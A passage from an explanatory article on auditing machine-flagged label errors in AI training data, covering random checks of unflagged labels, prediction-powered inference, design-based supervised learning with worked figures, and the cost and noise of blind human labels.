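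Suppose a second tool examines the 905 unflagged labels in the 1,000-label example. Like the first, it finds 80% of random slips and 5% of learned errors, but within each type its misses are independent of the first tool's. It finds about 10 of the 12 remaining slips and 2 of the 38 learned errors. A perfect reviewer could then reduce the 50 errors to 38, but 36 of those would be errors that both models had learned. To do better, the second model needs different weaknesses, which probably means training it on different data.

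Labels that several models agree on can still be good enough for some purposes. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a study of software that matches company reports to accounting rules, compared training on 1,616 human-labelled pairs with training on 4,930 pairs on which three language models agreed. The results were similar overall, though the human labels worked better for rules that had appeared in training and the models' labels worked better for rules that had not. There were about three times as many model labels, so the comparison doesn't show that each was as good as a human one.

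*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, points out that agreement among language-model judges can't reveal a bias they all share. Its developers therefore had people label 219 cases without seeing the models' verdicts. They chose 119 at random and the other 100 from cases where the models disagreed.

### A random check of the unflagged examples

With random sampling, neither the model nor a person chooses the examples. Letting the reviewer choose, as in explanatory guided learning, can also find unflagged errors, but only a random sample lets the developer estimate how many errors remain.

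In the 1,000-label example, the tool left 905 labels unflagged, and 50 of them, or 5.5%, are wrong. A random sample of 200 should therefore contain about 11 errors. If p is the share of errors in the sample, n the sample size and N the number of unflagged labels, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ]

The last fraction reduces the uncertainty because the sample covers a large part of the 905. With p = 0.055, the interval is 5.5% ± 2.8 points, or about 25 to 75 wrong labels.

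That range is wide, but it shows that the unflagged labels aren't all clean. It also allows an estimate of the tool's detection rate, which a review of flags alone can't provide. A perfect reviewer found 50 errors among the flags, so the detection rate is about 50%, and probably between 40% and 67%. About eight of the 11 errors in the sample should be learned ones. If most of those are votes against refusals, the reviewer may recognize the pattern, and the developer can search the whole dataset for it.

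A fixed pass mark would waste much of this information. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, inspects a random 20% of each batch of human labels and has someone else redo the batch if more than 10% are wrong. This is a reasonable way to catch a careless annotator, but the 905 labels would usually pass, and all the learned errors outside the sample would remain.

For large datasets, the precision of an estimated error rate depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. Xiao and Aranguri's probe left about 348,000 pairs outside its top 30,000. Reviewing a sample of 200 at a minute per pair would take a little over three hours, and an estimated error rate of 5.5% would have a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Halving that margin would take 800 pairs. Rare errors are harder to detect, because a sample of 200 could contain none even if the true rate were as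 high as 1.5%, or about 5,200 pairs.

A simulation of checks on US food-assistance payments suggests that reviewing unflagged cases also makes the outcome depend less on the tool. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), when only AI-flagged cases were reviewed, 21 jurisdictions reached their target if the AI detected every detectable error, and 17 did if it detected 60% of them. With ordinary review of other cases added, 27 and 25 did.

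### Prediction-powered inference

A random check ignores what the tool predicted about the examples outside the sample. Prediction-powered inference uses those predictions and corrects them with the human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this as the simplest estimator, for an average:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) − (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) − yᵢ]

The first sum is the average prediction over N examples without human labels. The second is the average amount by which the predictions exceed the human labels, yᵢ, on n randomly chosen examples. Subtracting the second from the first removes the bias, whatever its cause.

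Suppose the tool flags 9.5% of the 1,000 training labels. A typical random sample of 200 from the whole dataset contains 19 flagged labels (9.5%) and 20 wrong ones (10%), so the flag rate is 0.5 percentage points too low. Adding that difference to 9.5% gives an estimate of 10%, which is correct.

The gain in precision depends on the tool. The margin of error depends on how much y varies when only human labels are used, but mainly on how much f − y varies when the tool's predictions are added. That variation is small for an accurate model, but this tool makes almost as many mistakes as there are wrong labels, so its predictions make the estimate slightly less precise. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this weakness by multiplying every prediction by a number, λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the predictions, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the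 Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased.

| Method, with 200 blind labels | Margin of error around 10% |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±3.8 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ (about 0.47) | ±3.3 points |

The better the model, the fewer human labels are needed. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted how many they needed to establish a result in six scientific datasets, with and without a model's predictions. With predictions, a question about proteins took 316 labels instead of 799, and one about spiral galaxies took 189 instead of 449. The smallest reduction was about 15%. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping a language model's probability for every possible label, instead of only its top choice, can also reduce the number of human labels needed.

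### Why known sampling probabilities remove the bias

Developers will usually want to check flagged examples more often than others. Design-based supervised learning allows this, provided that they know each example's chance of selection. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each label with a corrected value:

ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Rᵢ / πᵢ) × (yᵢ − gᵢ)

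Here gᵢ is the model's prediction, yᵢ is the expert's answer, and πᵢ is the probability of selecting example i for checking. Rᵢ is 1 if the expert checked the example and 0 if not.

An example's corrected value is the prediction unless the expert checked it. Each correction the expert makes counts for more than one example, to represent similar ones that nobody checked. Because Rᵢ is 1 with probability πᵢ, the average of Rᵢ/πᵢ over all possible draws is 1, so the average of ỹᵢ is gᵢ + (yᵢ − gᵢ) = yᵢ. The prediction gᵢ cancels out, so even a badly biased prediction does not bias the final average.

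Suppose a perfect reviewer checks all 95 flags and a random 200 of the 905 unflagged labels, and that gᵢ is 0 for every unflagged label because the tool classes it as correct. The 50 errors among the flags count once each, since their selection probability is 1. Each of the 11 errors in the sample counts 905/200, or about 4.5 times, which adds 50. The estimated total is 100 errors, which matches the true number. The margin of error is 2.5 percentage points either way, compared with 2.9 if the same 295 checks were drawn at random from the whole dataset. The reviewer has also corrected every flagged error.

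The formula fails if any πᵢ is 0, as it is for all 905 unflagged labels when people review only the flags.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on real text datasets. They used a language model's labels and 100 expert labels to estimate how common each category was.

| Typical error in the estimate | Model's labels only | 100 expert labels only | Both, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation (model 78% accurate) | 9.2 points | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
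| Toxicity (model 57% accurate) | 34.9 points | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |

Most of the improvement over the model's labels comes from the expert labels themselves. An accurate model makes 100 expert labels as useful as about 135, while a poor one adds almost nothing. The corrected values are suitable only for averages, because a value like 4.5 can't label a single example. A developer therefore learns how many errors remain but still has to find them.

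### Are blind labels worth their cost?

Human labels cost more than a model's. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers on either 3,800 human labels or 24,774 labels from a language model. The model's labels cost a tenth as much in total, so each human label was about 65 times as expensive. The classifiers trained on the model's labels did better in three of four comparisons. Akter and colleagues put the cost of human analysis of long documents at about $48 per document for each analyst. At that rate, 200 checks would cost $9,600.

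Much of the money may also pay for unusable work. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), crowd workers spent an average of 2 minutes 20 seconds on each label, and the researchers rejected 49% of the submissions. At that rate, 200 usable labels would take about 15 hours of paid work.

These figures are a good reason not to label a whole training set by hand, but a check needs only a few hundred labels. At a minute each, a person would need 500 hours to read Xiao and Aranguri's 30,000 swapped pairs, and fifteen hours is 3% of that.

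Noise in the reviewer's labels is the more serious objection. Suppose the person checking the 200 unflagged labels is wrong 5% of the time. They will recognize about 10 of the 11 errors but also mark about 9 of the 189 correct labels as wrong, so the estimated error rate will be about 10% instead of 5.5%. Taking the majority of three independent blind labels lowers the estimate to about 6% but triples the work. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate expert labels, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem.

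People can be consistent when the categories are clear. The three annotators for *INFUSE* reached a kappa of 0.85, and only 3 of the 219 cases ended in a tie. But a majority vote helps only if people's mistakes are independent, and Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, warn that annotators can agree perfectly while sharing a misconception. For example, all 12 of Dong and colleagues' experts accepted a biology video that placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, an error the AI detected. A blind check should therefore allow for later corrections, as long as the blind labels stay on record. If the checkers see the suggestions first, as most of the workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment did, the check loses the independence that makes it worth doing.

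### Trying the safeguards on interpretability flags

The closest existing evidence comes from one person's habits rather than a trial. Kim and colleagues noticed anchoring in the expert who read the descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features first.

A developer could run a proper trial by drawing 200 of the 30,000 pairs that the OLMo 2 probe ranked highest and 200 of the other 348,000, shuffling them, and asking people to choose the better reply without seeing any labels or scores. At a minute per pair, one person could finish in under seven hours. The answers for the highest-ranked pairs would show what share of the swaps people support, to within seven percentage points, and the rest would show what share of the unflagged pairs they would also swap.

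The developer would first have to write down a policy on matters such as satire, or the answers would reflect each reviewer's own views. Flagged examples that look harmless, such as Anthropic's role-play requests, would still need a retraining experiment.
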